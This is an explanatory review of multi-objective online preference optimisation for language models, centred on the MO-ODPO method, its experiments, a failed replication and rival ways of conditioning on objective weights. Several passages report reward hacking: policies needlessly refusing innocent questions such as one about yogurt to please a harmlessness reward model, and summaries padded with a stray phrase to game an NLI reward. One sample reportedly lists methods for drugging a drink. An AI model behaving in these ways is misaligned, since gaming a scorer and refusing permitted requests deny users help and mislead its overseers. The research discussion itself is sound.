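# Multi-objective online preference optimisation, and whether objective weights change what a language model does

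## Objectives, weights and preference optimisation

Multi-objective preference optimisation fine-tunes a language model on several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, using comparisons between pairs of responses. In the online form, the responses come from the model being trained rather than from a fixed dataset. Some of these methods produce a single model that takes the user's request along with objective weights, which are numbers that set how much each objective should count. A company could then run one model and set it to be franker for professional locksmiths than for the general public. The weights are useful only if changing them changes the model's answers, which the training procedure does not guarantee.

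Suppose a person asks a chatbot how to open a locked car without the key. The person may own the car or may be about to steal it. Step-by-step instructions are the most helpful reply but also the riskiest, and a refusal avoids the risk by giving no help. To train on this conflict, developers need numerical scores, which they get from reward models. A reward model is usually a language model with a modified last layer that reads a request and a response and outputs a score. One reward model scores helpfulness and another scores harmlessness.

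Objective weights then set the exchange rate between the two scores. They are non-negative and sum to one. (Many papers call them "preferences", a word that also means a person's choice between two responses.) With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the overall score of a reply is

s = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness

The general name for turning several scores into one number is scalarisation, and the weighted sum, or linear scalarisation, is its commonest form in this field. Take four possible replies to the question about the car, with invented scores out of ten:

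| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | s at w = 0.2 | s at w = 0.5 | s at w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full instructions | 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 2. Refusal | 1 | 9 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| 3. Names the tools, omits the steps | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4. A muddled version of reply 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.2 |

### What a weighted sum can miss

Reply 3 is as harmless as reply 4 and more helpful, so nobody who cares about these two objectives has a reason to choose reply 4. One result Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable results that no other attainable result dominates. Here it consists of replies 1, 2 and 3, since switching between any two of them improves one objective and worsens the other.

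Yet no value of w selects reply 3. Its weighted sum is always 4, and the better of replies 1 and 2 never scores below 5. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this geometrically in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. On a plot of the replies' helpfulness against their harmlessness, the weights set the slope of a straight line, and picking the highest sum means sliding that line inwards until it first touches a point. Reply 3 lies behind the line that joins replies 1 and 2, so the sliding line always meets one of those two first. If reply 3 had scored 6 on both objectives, it would have been beyond that joining line and won at every w between 0.375 and 0.625.

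*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a less contrived example. A mining company can send its equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with some of both. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, although no weighted sum of the two yields ranks it first. Other formulas can select such options. Tchebycheff scalarisation, in its basic form, sets an ideal target for each objective, multiplies each reply's shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight, and chooses the reply whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With a target of 9 on both objectives and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 4 for replies 1 and 2 and 2.5 for reply 3, so reply 3 wins. *SURF* (2026) lists this formula among the scalarisation methods widely used for multi-objective problems in general.

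How much the dent matters for language models is less clear than many papers suggest. A language model is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, so it could give reply 1 half the time and reply 2 the other half. Its average scores would then be 5 and 5, better than reply 3 on both counts, so the dent disappears when policies are judged by their averages. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write that weighted sums with varying weights can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but not always if policies must be deterministic. They add that even when policies may randomise, the weights may control the result poorly. In the car example, for instance, the best policy always refuses when w is below 0.5 and always gives full instructions when w is above 0.5, while at exactly 0.5 every mixture of the two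 ties.

Each user also receives a single reply, not an average of many. The 2014 survey remarks that choosing a patient's treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate. The same applies to randomly giving a user who asks for a balanced answer either instructions for burglary or a refusal.

Lu and colleagues think this limit is especially serious in online training, because the relation between a model's parameters and its scores is highly non-linear. They therefore adjust the training signal as the model learns. On mathematics problems, with accuracy, brevity and clarity as objectives, one version of their method raised mean accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent under accuracy-focused weights but lowered it from 83.2 to 82.5 per cent under balanced weights, both with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. These results are uneven, and they don't establish that the method works by overcoming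 the limit. Lu and colleagues also report that some objectives are quicker to learn than others and keep receiving equal effort after they have stopped improving, which could also explain the gains.

### From human feedback to direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older method of training a model on people's judgements. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe it in three phases. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on good examples. They then have this model write pairs of responses, ask people which of each pair is better, and fit a reward model r to the choices. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the last phase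 a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the model from the first phase, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant β sets the strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

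Rafailov and colleagues observed that this problem has an exact solution. For a request x, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it runs over all possible responses. But one can turn the equation round and express the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the request. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ is

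L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] )

Training on this loss needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly for pairs the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

The smaller β is, the further training on preferences can move the policy from the reference model. At the start the two are equal, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻, so that the ratio between them grows fourfold. With β = 1, the policy then implies an 80 per cent chance that people prefer y⁺. With β = 0.1, the ratio must grow about a millionfold (4¹⁰) to imply the same 80 per cent.

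### Reading pairs from a dataset or sampling them

In the original version of DPO, developers collect the preference pairs once. As training proceeds, the policy becomes less like the model that wrote the responses, so it learns from comparisons between responses it may no longer produce. Online DPO uses the same loss but generates new pairs during training. At each step, the current policy writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the loss is computed on that pair. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version that uses a second language model as the judge, because consulting people at every step would be too expensive. A reward model can also be the judge.

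*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the fairest comparison of online and offline training. It used a loss similar to DPO's and changed only where the responses came from. On four datasets, including Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets, online training generally won more side-by-side comparisons at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and it always reached a higher peak win rate. The difference at the peak was smaller for harmlessness than for helpfulness. Extra human data cannot explain the result, because the online judge was trained on the same human preference data as the offline method. The offline method also had the benefit of a search over training settings. Larger policies did not close the gap. Offline training did improve when its data resembled the starting model's own output,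 which is roughly what an online method has in its first steps. The study used controlled conditions and did not include the strongest models of its time, so the size of the gap may differ in other settings.

Online training loses some of DPO's savings because the model must again generate text during training and, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out, frequent calls to the judge cost money. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that the method also remains constrained by what the learner produces. This second limit matters more for models with adjustable weights. A policy that always refuses to discuss locked cars will write two refusals, and a judge choosing between them cannot teach it reply 3.

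### One model for each setting of the weights

The older way to serve users who want different balances between objectives was to train a separate model, or specialist, for each balance. In multi-objective RLHF, developers fix the weights, replace the single reward with the weighted sum of the objectives' rewards, and run RLHF. They repeat the run for each setting of the weights. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) documents a persistent problem with training on combined scores, in which some objectives improve while others get worse.

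The exact solution above still holds when the weighted sum replaces r, and it shows how β affects the policy's response to the weights. With w = 0.6, the weighted sums for replies 1 and 2 differ by 1.6. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability, the best policy with β = 1 gives full instructions about five times as often as it refuses. With β = 0.1, the ratio is nearly nine million to one, so the weight effectively determines which reply the policy gives.

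Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, brought the same idea to DPO under the name MODPO. Their method is offline. It takes a dataset of comparisons on one objective, say helpfulness with weight w, and a reward model for the other, and it puts the second objective into the loss as a margin:

L = −log σ( (β / w) × Δ − ((1 − w) / w) × [h(y⁺) − h(y⁻)] )

Here Δ is the difference of the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, h is the harmlessness reward, and y⁺ is the response that people found more helpful. Suppose y⁺ is the full instructions and y⁻ is the refusal. With the scores in the table, h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) is −8. At w = 0.8 the loss is lowest when Δ is 4.8/β, and the policy moves towards the instructions. At w = 0.5 the loss is lowest when Δ is zero. At w = 0.2 it is lowest when Δ is −4.8/β, and the policy moves towards the refusal, although the label in the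 dataset still marks the instructions as the more helpful reply.

In theory, MODPO and multi-objective RLHF share the same optimum. Zhou and colleagues compared them on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset that judges helpfulness and harmlessness separately, training one model at each of six weights from 0 to 1. Under simulated feedback, MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good overall. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while multi-objective RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because a model can score well on harmlessness by refusing. MODPO needed 4.0 GPU-hours per model, compared with 13.8 for multi-objective RLHF. It also beat a simpler method that trains on both datasets at once and weights the two DPO losses. The evaluations were automatic, and MODPO assumes that what people want is a weighted sum of the objectives.

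*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) returns to adding up DPO losses, but recomputes the coefficients at every step so that easy objectives do not dominate hard ones. The method improved the net win rate of a 2.6-billion-parameter model by 2.3 percentage points. However, it produces a single compromise between the objectives, which the user cannot adjust.

Cheaper training does not solve the problem of numbers. If weights move in fixed steps and must sum to one, the count of possible settings, and so of specialists, grows as follows:

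| Objectives | Models at steps of 0.2 | Models at steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 11 |
| 3 | 21 | 66 |
| 4 | 56 | 286 |
| 5 | 126 | 1,001 |

MODPO takes four GPU-hours to train each model, so the 286 models for four objectives would take more than 1,100 GPU-hours. An operator would also have to store them all and route each request to the right one. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) consider this infeasible because what people want varies widely between users and over time.

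The alternative to training a specialist for each set of objective weights is a conditioned policy, a single model that receives the weights with the request and should answer as the specialist for those weights would. Gupta and colleagues train such a model with online DPO by writing the weights into the prompt. A specialist trained at w = 0.2 has that balance fixed in its parameters, whereas a conditioned policy has to learn to change its answers in response to a few digits in the prompt. It can reach a respectable average score by using one acceptable compromise for all weights, so that score alone does not show whether the weights affect its answers.

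## Multi-objective online DPO and its experiments

Gupta and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, Google and the University of Maryland, named their method Multi-Objective Online DPO (MO-ODPO) and describe it as the first use of online DPO with several objectives. It differs from ordinary online DPO in two ways. The prompt contains the objective weights, and the same weights determine which of two sampled responses is preferred. The model can learn about the weights only from the connection between the weights in the prompt and the choice of preferred response.

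### One training step

Training goes through a set of prompts, usually more than once. For each prompt, the procedure is:

1. Draw a weight for each objective from a Dirichlet distribution and round it to one decimal place, for instance 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness.
2. Put a short system instruction in front of the user's request that names each objective and gives its weight.
3. Sample two responses to this extended prompt from the current policy.
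4. Score both responses with every reward model. The reward models see the original request and the response, but not the weights.
5. Combine each response's scores into one overall score, using the weighted sum.
6. Label the response with the higher overall score as preferred and the other as rejected.
7. Compute the DPO loss on this pair, with the extended prompt as the input, and update the policy.

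Because the reward models are not given the weights, a given response gets the same helpfulness and harmlessness scores at every setting. The weights affect the label only through the sum in step 5.

Separate reward models also remove the need for a dataset in which every response has a label for every objective, which some earlier methods require. Gupta and colleagues point out that datasets for different objectives usually contain different responses, and that collecting labels for all objectives at once is laborious. In MO-ODPO, the helpfulness model can learn from one dataset and the harmlessness model from another. In principle the policy could score its own responses, using the reward that DPO implicitly defines, but this seems to be less accurate. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026), explicit preference models classified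 generated responses more accurately than implicit ones.

Gupta and colleagues computed the reference model's probabilities in step 7 with and without the weights prefix and found that it made no difference to their results. The prefix could have distorted those probabilities, because the reference model was not trained on prompts with weights in them.

They set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.01. For the policy to imply an 80 per cent preference for one response, the ratio between the two responses' probabilities then has to grow by a factor of 4¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁶⁰, compared with about a million when β = 0.1. A response's probability is a product over as many as 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), so this factor is less extreme than it looks, but the penalty is still weak.

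### Drawing the weights

The Dirichlet distribution is a standard way of drawing several non-negative numbers that sum to one. Gupta and colleagues control it with a single parameter, α. For two objectives, the probability density at weight w is proportional to

[w × (1 − w)]^(α − 1)

When α is 1, the exponent is zero and every weight is equally likely. When α is below 1, most draws land near the ends, where one objective gets nearly all the weight. Values above 1 concentrate the draws around equal weights. With ordinary rounding to one decimal place, the chances work out as follows:

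| α | Chance that w rounds to 0.0 or 1.0 | Chance that w rounds to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 13% |

Even with α = 1, each of the two extreme settings comes up half as often as any setting in between, because only numbers below 0.05 round to 0.0 and only those above 0.95 round to 1.0.

Gupta and colleagues tried five values of α between 0.3 and 1.5. The best was 1.0 on one of their benchmarks and 0.7 on the other, and a bad choice could leave the policy nearly unresponsive to the weights. A developer with new objectives therefore has to search for α over several training runs, although the method is meant to need only one.

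### Which pairs teach the model about the weights

Suppose the policy has written two responses to a prompt. Response A scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and response B scores 0.5 and 0.7. With weight w on helpfulness, the overall scores are

A: 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w

B: 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.2w

The two are equal when 0.7w = 0.4, so at w = 4/7, or about 0.57. Below that B wins, and above it A wins. Now add a response C, which scores 0.9 and 0.8:

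| Response | Scores | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

C beats both A and B at every weight, so a pair of C and A gets the same label whatever weights the prefix contains. Training on that pair improves the policy on both objectives but doesn't teach it to respond to the weights. The order of A and B depends on the weights, and only such weight-sensitive pairs can teach the policy to adjust its responses to them.

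If one response leads by a on the first objective and the other leads by b on the second, their order changes at w = b / (a + b). For A and B, a = 0.3 and b = 0.4. If one response leads on both objectives, the order never changes.

The model writes new responses each time, so it will hardly ever be trained on the same pair twice with different weights and has to learn the pattern from many different pairs. Over many prompts where one response resembles A and the other resembles B, with α = 1, the weight rounds to 0.6 or more in about 45 per cent of cases, and the label then favours the response like A. In the other 55 per cent it favours the one like B. A policy that uses the prefix can fit both sets of labels, but if a policy ignores the prefix, the updates mostly cancel, with a slight drift towards B. Training on pairs like C and A still raises that policy's scores, so a model can improve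 steadily under this method and learn little about the weights.

Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, note another property of the labels, that they record only the order of the two responses. Response A leads B by 0.02 at w = 0.6 and by 0.3 at w = 1.0, but both cases produce the same label and the same loss. The margin in MODPO's loss, by contrast, gives a large difference in scores more effect than a small one. The MO-ODPO rule discards the size of the difference, which matters most for near-ties, because a small error in either reward model is enough to reverse their order. Without this information, the trained policy also need not approach the exact solution given above for a weighted reward, in which the odds between two responses depend on how far apart their scores are.

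The labels also depend on the scale of each reward. If the helpfulness model gave scores ten times as large, A and B would score 8 and 5 on helpfulness. The order would change at w = 0.12 instead of 0.57, and helpfulness would decide the label at nine of the eleven settings. Gupta and colleagues avoid this by rescaling all rewards to lie roughly between 0 and 1, which requires knowing each reward's range in advance.

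The share of pairs that are weight-sensitive depends on the objectives. Lee and colleagues took responses from a fine-tuned model that they had not yet optimised for either objective, and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. For helpfulness and harmlessness on Anthropic's data, the order matched in 26 per cent of pairs, so nearly three-quarters were weight-sensitive. For the quality and faithfulness of summaries, it matched in 44 per cent. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) measured conflict between objectives in existing preference datasets and found the highest rate, 77 per cent, between helpfulness and brevity. None of these figures accounts for how far apart the scores are, so some of the pairs will be near-ties.

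### The experiments

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on two benchmarks. Anthropic-HH consists of human comparisons of chatbot replies, and they used it to train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In TL;DR, the model summarises Reddit posts. One reward model scores the summary's quality, and another, the NLI (natural language inference) reward, scores whether the post supports the summary's claims. The objectives conflict in TL;DR too, because the NLI reward favours short summaries while the quality reward favours comprehensive ones.

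The policies were two Google language models, PaLM 2 XS and the smaller PaLM 2 XXS, both already trained to follow instructions. The reward models were also PaLM 2 XS. To draw a front, Gupta and colleagues set the first weight to eleven values from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, had the model answer the validation prompts at each setting, and plotted the average scores.

Two of the five methods compared train a separate model for each objective and then average the models' parameters, a technique known as souping. Two others train a single model with the objective weights in the prompt.

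| Training algorithm | Separate models, averaged | One model, weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Rewarded Soups | P-MORL |
| Online DPO | Online-DPO soups | MO-ODPO |

The fifth method, Rewards-in-Context, uses supervised fine-tuning and puts target scores in the prompt instead of weights.

The comparison is meant to give each method the same amount of computation. MO-ODPO and P-MORL trained for two epochs (passes over the prompts), and each souping method trained two models for one epoch. Rewards-in-Context got ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning over three stages, because each epoch took only about 0.8 hours, compared with 4.4 for reinforcement learning and 5.2 for MO-ODPO. At these rates, MO-ODPO trained for 10.4 hours and the two reinforcement learning methods for 8.8 each. This slightly favours MO-ODPO, though probably not by enough to explain the results.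 The match also depends on having only two objectives, since with five the souping methods would have to train five models.

On both benchmarks and with both policy sizes, MO-ODPO's front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, P-MORL and Rewards-in-Context. Its eleven points were evenly spaced, while P-MORL's front was less steerable. Gupta and colleagues report one run per experiment, so readers can't tell how much the fronts would vary between training runs.

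They also plotted the fronts on TL;DR after one, two and three epochs. After one epoch, MO-ODPO already scored higher than Rewards-in-Context, but its eleven points lay close together. They moved much further apart in the later epochs. Rewards-in-Context had a wide front early on, but further training did not improve it. Anthropic-HH showed a similar pattern. So MO-ODPO's scores rise before the steering develops. This fits the earlier account of the pairs, since every pair can improve the responses but only some carry information about the weights. A developer who stops training as soon as the scores look good may therefore stop before the steering has developed.

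### Does MO-ODPO dominate the alternatives?

Gupta and colleagues state in the abstract that MO-ODPO "Pareto-dominates existing baselines", but the results section makes an exception for online-DPO soups. The abstract could be defended on the grounds that online-DPO soups were a combination put together for the comparison, not an existing method. But someone who read only the abstract would not learn that the claim excludes one of the four alternatives.

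One front dominates another if, for every point on the second, some point on the first is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. MO-ODPO's front does not dominate that of online-DPO soups because the soups reached the highest score of any method on each objective taken singly. No point on MO-ODPO's front is as helpful as the soups' most helpful point, so none can dominate it, and the same is true of the soups' best point on the other objective.

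Gupta and colleagues add that MO-ODPO has a better trade-off than every baseline at every point. This is hard to accept at the ends of the range, since the soup scores higher at w = 1.0, where only helpfulness counts. The claim is more plausible in the middle. A model trained only on helpfulness does badly on harmlessness, and vice versa. Averaging the two models' parameters does not fully fix this, whereas MO-ODPO trains on both objectives together. On this evidence, MO-ODPO is the better choice for balanced answers and the soup is better for the extremes, though the soup requires keeping two models and averaging them for each new setting.

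Comparing the methods also helps to show where the gains come from. Rewarded Soups and online-DPO soups differ only in the training algorithm, and MO-ODPO dominates Rewarded Soups but not online-DPO soups. Some of its advantage over Rewarded Soups must therefore come from online DPO rather than from putting the objective weights in the prompt. P-MORL and MO-ODPO also differ mainly in the algorithm, and MO-ODPO steers better. The paper is therefore better evidence for online DPO over REINFORCE, the simple reinforcement learning algorithm it used, than for prompts over souping.

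The appendices compare MO-ODPO with specialists, each trained at one of five settings (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). Gupta and colleagues found MO-ODPO comparable to specialists trained with online DPO, although the five specialists together used two and a half times as much computation. This is an impressive result for a single model, but each specialist trained for one epoch and MO-ODPO for two. Since MO-ODPO improved with more epochs, the specialists might have too, and training each for a second epoch would show whether the single model still matches them. Specialists trained with reinforcement learning did worse than MO-ODPO. Those trained with MODPO, the offline method of Zhou and colleagues, formed a strong front on Anthropic-HH but did poorly on TL;DR, possibly because the two preference datasets for TL;DR are very different.

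Two further checks adjust the scores. The first adjusts for how far each policy has moved from the reference model, and MO-ODPO stays ahead. (The printed formula adds the KL divergence to the reward instead of subtracting it, presumably by mistake.) The second subtracts 0.002 for every token in the response. Responses can be up to 128 tokens long, so the penalty can reach about a quarter of the reward scale. MO-ODPO still leads, but the curves are much closer together. Its responses were longer on average, and reward models often give longer responses higher scores, so length may explain a good part of the gap between the methods. Gupta and colleagues leave this issue for future work.

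### Checks that do not use the training rewards

All of these fronts are measured with the reward models that the policies were trained against. A policy can learn to score higher on a reward model without improving by any other standard, which is known as reward hacking, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the risk. Lee and colleagues found a clear case in their experiments with a harmlessness reward model trained on Anthropic's data. When harmlessness had a high weight, the policies refused innocent questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, but another harmlessness model that was not used in training gave them low scores. If the reward models in the MO-ODPO experiments had the same flaw, some of the measured gain in harmlessness would come from needless refusals.

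Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger Google model that was not used in the training, to compare 1,000 responses from MO-ODPO with those of each baseline. At weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, it judged which response was more helpful, and with the weights reversed it judged which was more harmless. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted a verdict only if it was the same both times. A method won on a prompt if it was better on one of the two questions and no worse on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15 per cent higher than those of the baselines, with clearer differences on Anthropic-HH than on TL;DR.

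This supports the claim that MO-ODPO produces better responses more firmly than the claim that it steers better, because Gemini compared different methods at the same weights and never compared one method's responses across weights. A model that ignored its weights would be at a disadvantage against a rival that steered well, but it would still win if its standard response was both more helpful and more harmless than anything the rival produced. On TL;DR, the NLI reward is meant to measure whether a summary is true to the post, but Gemini judged which summary was more concise instead.

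The closest baseline to MO-ODPO also differs between the two evaluations. Online-DPO soups came closest on the reward models' scores, as the only baseline that MO-ODPO failed to dominate. With Gemini as the judge, MO-ODPO had its smallest margin against P-MORL. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as evidence that prompts work better than souping, but it may equally show that the fronts and the judge measure different things.

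The paper's sample answers give some idea of how steering affects responses. One user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, MO-ODPO advises against it and lists the risks. With 0.2, it declines to help and mentions fines and imprisonment. P-MORL explains how to fake a résumé at 0.8 and flatly refuses at 0.2. MO-ODPO's answers strike a good balance, as Gupta and colleagues say, but they are rather similar given how far apart the weights are. MO-ODPO's answers differ much more when the request is for help with drugging someone's drink. It lists methods along with a warning at 0.8 and refuses at 0.2.

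In the TL;DR example, P-MORL's two summaries are almost identical, although the NLI weight falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The main difference is that one ends with a stray "The post is about a". Gupta and colleagues say that such phrases appeared in most of P-MORL's summaries when the NLI weight was high, and regard them as reward hacking. A handful of examples cannot establish what is typical, but these show that neighbouring points on a plot may represent nearly identical text, and that a gap between points may come from a phrase no user would want.

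Gupta and colleagues conclude that conditioning on weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them", and they name better adherence to the weights as a task for future research.

### Replication and later methods

The experiments also used PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0, which date from 2023 and are several generations behind the models of late 2026. Responses had at most 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, so the results do not cover long answers or models that reason at length before they answer. Newer models follow written instructions better, which might make weights in a prompt easier to learn, but confirming this would require repeating the experiment with them.

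Lee and colleagues come closest to having done so, though with an old model of their own choosing. They had no MO-ODPO code that would run in their set-up, so they wrote their own. Their version kept the original loss, pair construction, prompt template and reward rescaling. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model fixed. They searched over three learning rates, three values of α and two of β, and trained on BeaverTails for four epochs. The fronts stayed collapsed, both for harmlessness with helpfulness and for humour with helpfulness. Extra epochs improved the scores a little without spreading them out.

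Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to their own setting and do not treat it as a refutation. They note that Gupta and colleagues trained a larger model for longer and adjusted all of its parameters. They suggest that the outcome depends mainly on how steerable the model is before training, because if its responses do not differ along both objectives, changing the objective weights cannot change a label.

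Some of this is convincing. The new runs may have been too short, since steering arrived late in the original experiments too. Lee and colleagues trained for more epochs, but BeaverTails is small. Four passes over its 30,000 examples come to 120,000 prompts, while two passes over the full Anthropic-HH training set, which they put at 161,000 examples, would come to more than 320,000. Model size is a weaker explanation, because MO-ODPO also produced a strong front with the smaller PaLM 2 XXS. A lack of weight-sensitive pairs is also doubtful. They found that the two reward models disagreed on about 74 per cent of pairs on BeaverTails, which leaves plenty to learn from, provided that the figure also holds for two responses to the same prompt.

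MAESTRO, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, gives a further reason not to attribute the failure entirely to the model. Like MO-ODPO, it states the weights in the prompt, and it produced a wide front with the same LLaMA model and the same kind of adapters. It differs in using reinforcement learning, in which the size of a score difference matters, and in explaining in the prompt what each objective means. Either difference could explain the better result, but the model was capable of following weights in a prompt, and MO-ODPO did not get it to do so. One failed reimplementation by the developers of a competing method is weak evidence against MO-ODPO, but there is no successful independent reimplementation.

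Later methods have tended to keep some parts of MO-ODPO and replace others. *One Model for All* (2026) keeps the weights in the prompt and samples responses online, but trains with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of DPO. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps the pairwise comparisons but drops the weights. It maximises one main objective while holding the others above minimum levels, and it learns from existing preference data. Neither paper tests whether online DPO is a good way to teach a model to respond to objective weights.

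The most recent evidence on weights in prompts comes from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. One of their baselines puts the weights in the prompt and trains online with reinforcement learning, though they do not test MO-ODPO itself. On Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the objectives, this baseline scored well and reached the highest harmlessness of any baseline. Yet across eleven settings of the weights, its mean helpfulness varied by only 0.300 and its mean harmlessness by 0.379. With their own method, which changes the model's parameters directly, the same means varied by 1.931 and 1.982. In three of the ten steps from one setting to the next, raising the weight on helpfulness made the prompt-conditioned model less helpful.

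## Ways of giving a model its weights

Developers have tried writing the objective weights into the prompt, using them to set the model's parameters, and using them to combine the output probabilities of several models. In a comparison by Karouzos and Aletras, a model given the weights in its prompt changed its answers far less than one whose parameters changed with the weights. How a model is given its weights may therefore matter as much as the training algorithm.

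### In the prompt

MO-ODPO's weights prefix adds almost no computation at serving time, since the model runs as it would for any other prompt, with only a few more tokens to process. The wording of the prefix can matter, however. In *Conditional Language Policy*, Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024) settled on a prefix that repeats each weight five times, such as "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4". Repetition helped the model attend to the numbers, although more repetition was not always better.

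A model responds poorly to such prefixes if it hasn't been trained on them. In *MATO*, Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026) put six settings of the weights for helpfulness and humour into the prompts of a model without this training. Its answers scored well, but the points for the six settings were badly spread along the front. Methods that trained on the two objectives gave smooth, evenly spread fronts, but their scores were generally lower and more of their answers exploited flaws in the reward models.

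One of those trained methods, *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), also uses the prompt, but puts reward values there instead of weights. The model learns by supervised fine-tuning to write a response that fits the scores in its prompt, so a user who wants a very helpful answer asks for a high helpfulness score. A weight of 0.8 on helpfulness does not specify which scores to ask for, and top scores on both helpfulness and harmlessness may be impossible to achieve in one response. Yang and colleagues convert weights into target scores with a rule based on the solution to a simplified optimisation problem.

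This method is attractive because training takes little compute. Yang and colleagues report that it used about 10 per cent of the GPU hours that multi-objective reinforcement learning did. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, it took 3.4 hours, compared with 143.8.

### In the parameters

Rewarded Soups, which Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Rewarded soups*, trains one specialist for each objective, all from the same starting model. At inference it averages their parameters, using the objective weights:

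θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w_m θ_m

Here θᵢ stands for all the parameters of the specialist for objective i. If a parameter is 0.2 in the first specialist and 0.6 in the second, and the first has a weight of 0.75, the averaged model uses 0.3. The server then runs the result as a single ordinary model.

Averaging the specialists' parameters works surprisingly well, given that a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Wang and colleagues explain this by linear mode connectivity, the finding that networks trained from a common start can often be joined by a straight line in parameter space along which performance stays good. Ramé and colleagues conclude that their method efficiently yields Pareto-optimal solutions. But training does not include evaluating an averaged model, so its quality at intermediate weights depends on how well the specialists combine.

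Conditional Language Policy (CLP), Wang and colleagues' method, trains the averaged model directly. It starts with one copy of the reference model's parameters for each objective. At each step it draws a set of weights, averages the copies using those weights, generates responses from the averaged model and scores them with the same weights. It then updates each copy in proportion to its weight. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the first copy's gradient is four times as large as the second's, and a copy with zero weight receives no gradient. The copies come to specialise as a result, but every mixture of them also gets some training.

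CLP need not copy the whole model. Wang and colleagues tried three versions:

- Full CLP copies all the parameters.
- Attention CLP copies only the attention layers, in which the model relates each token to the others.
- Last-layer CLP copies only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token.

In the largest model tested with all three rewards, the copied attention layers held about 20 per cent of the parameters. For three objectives, attention CLP therefore stores 1.4 times as many parameters as a single model, while full CLP stores three times as many.

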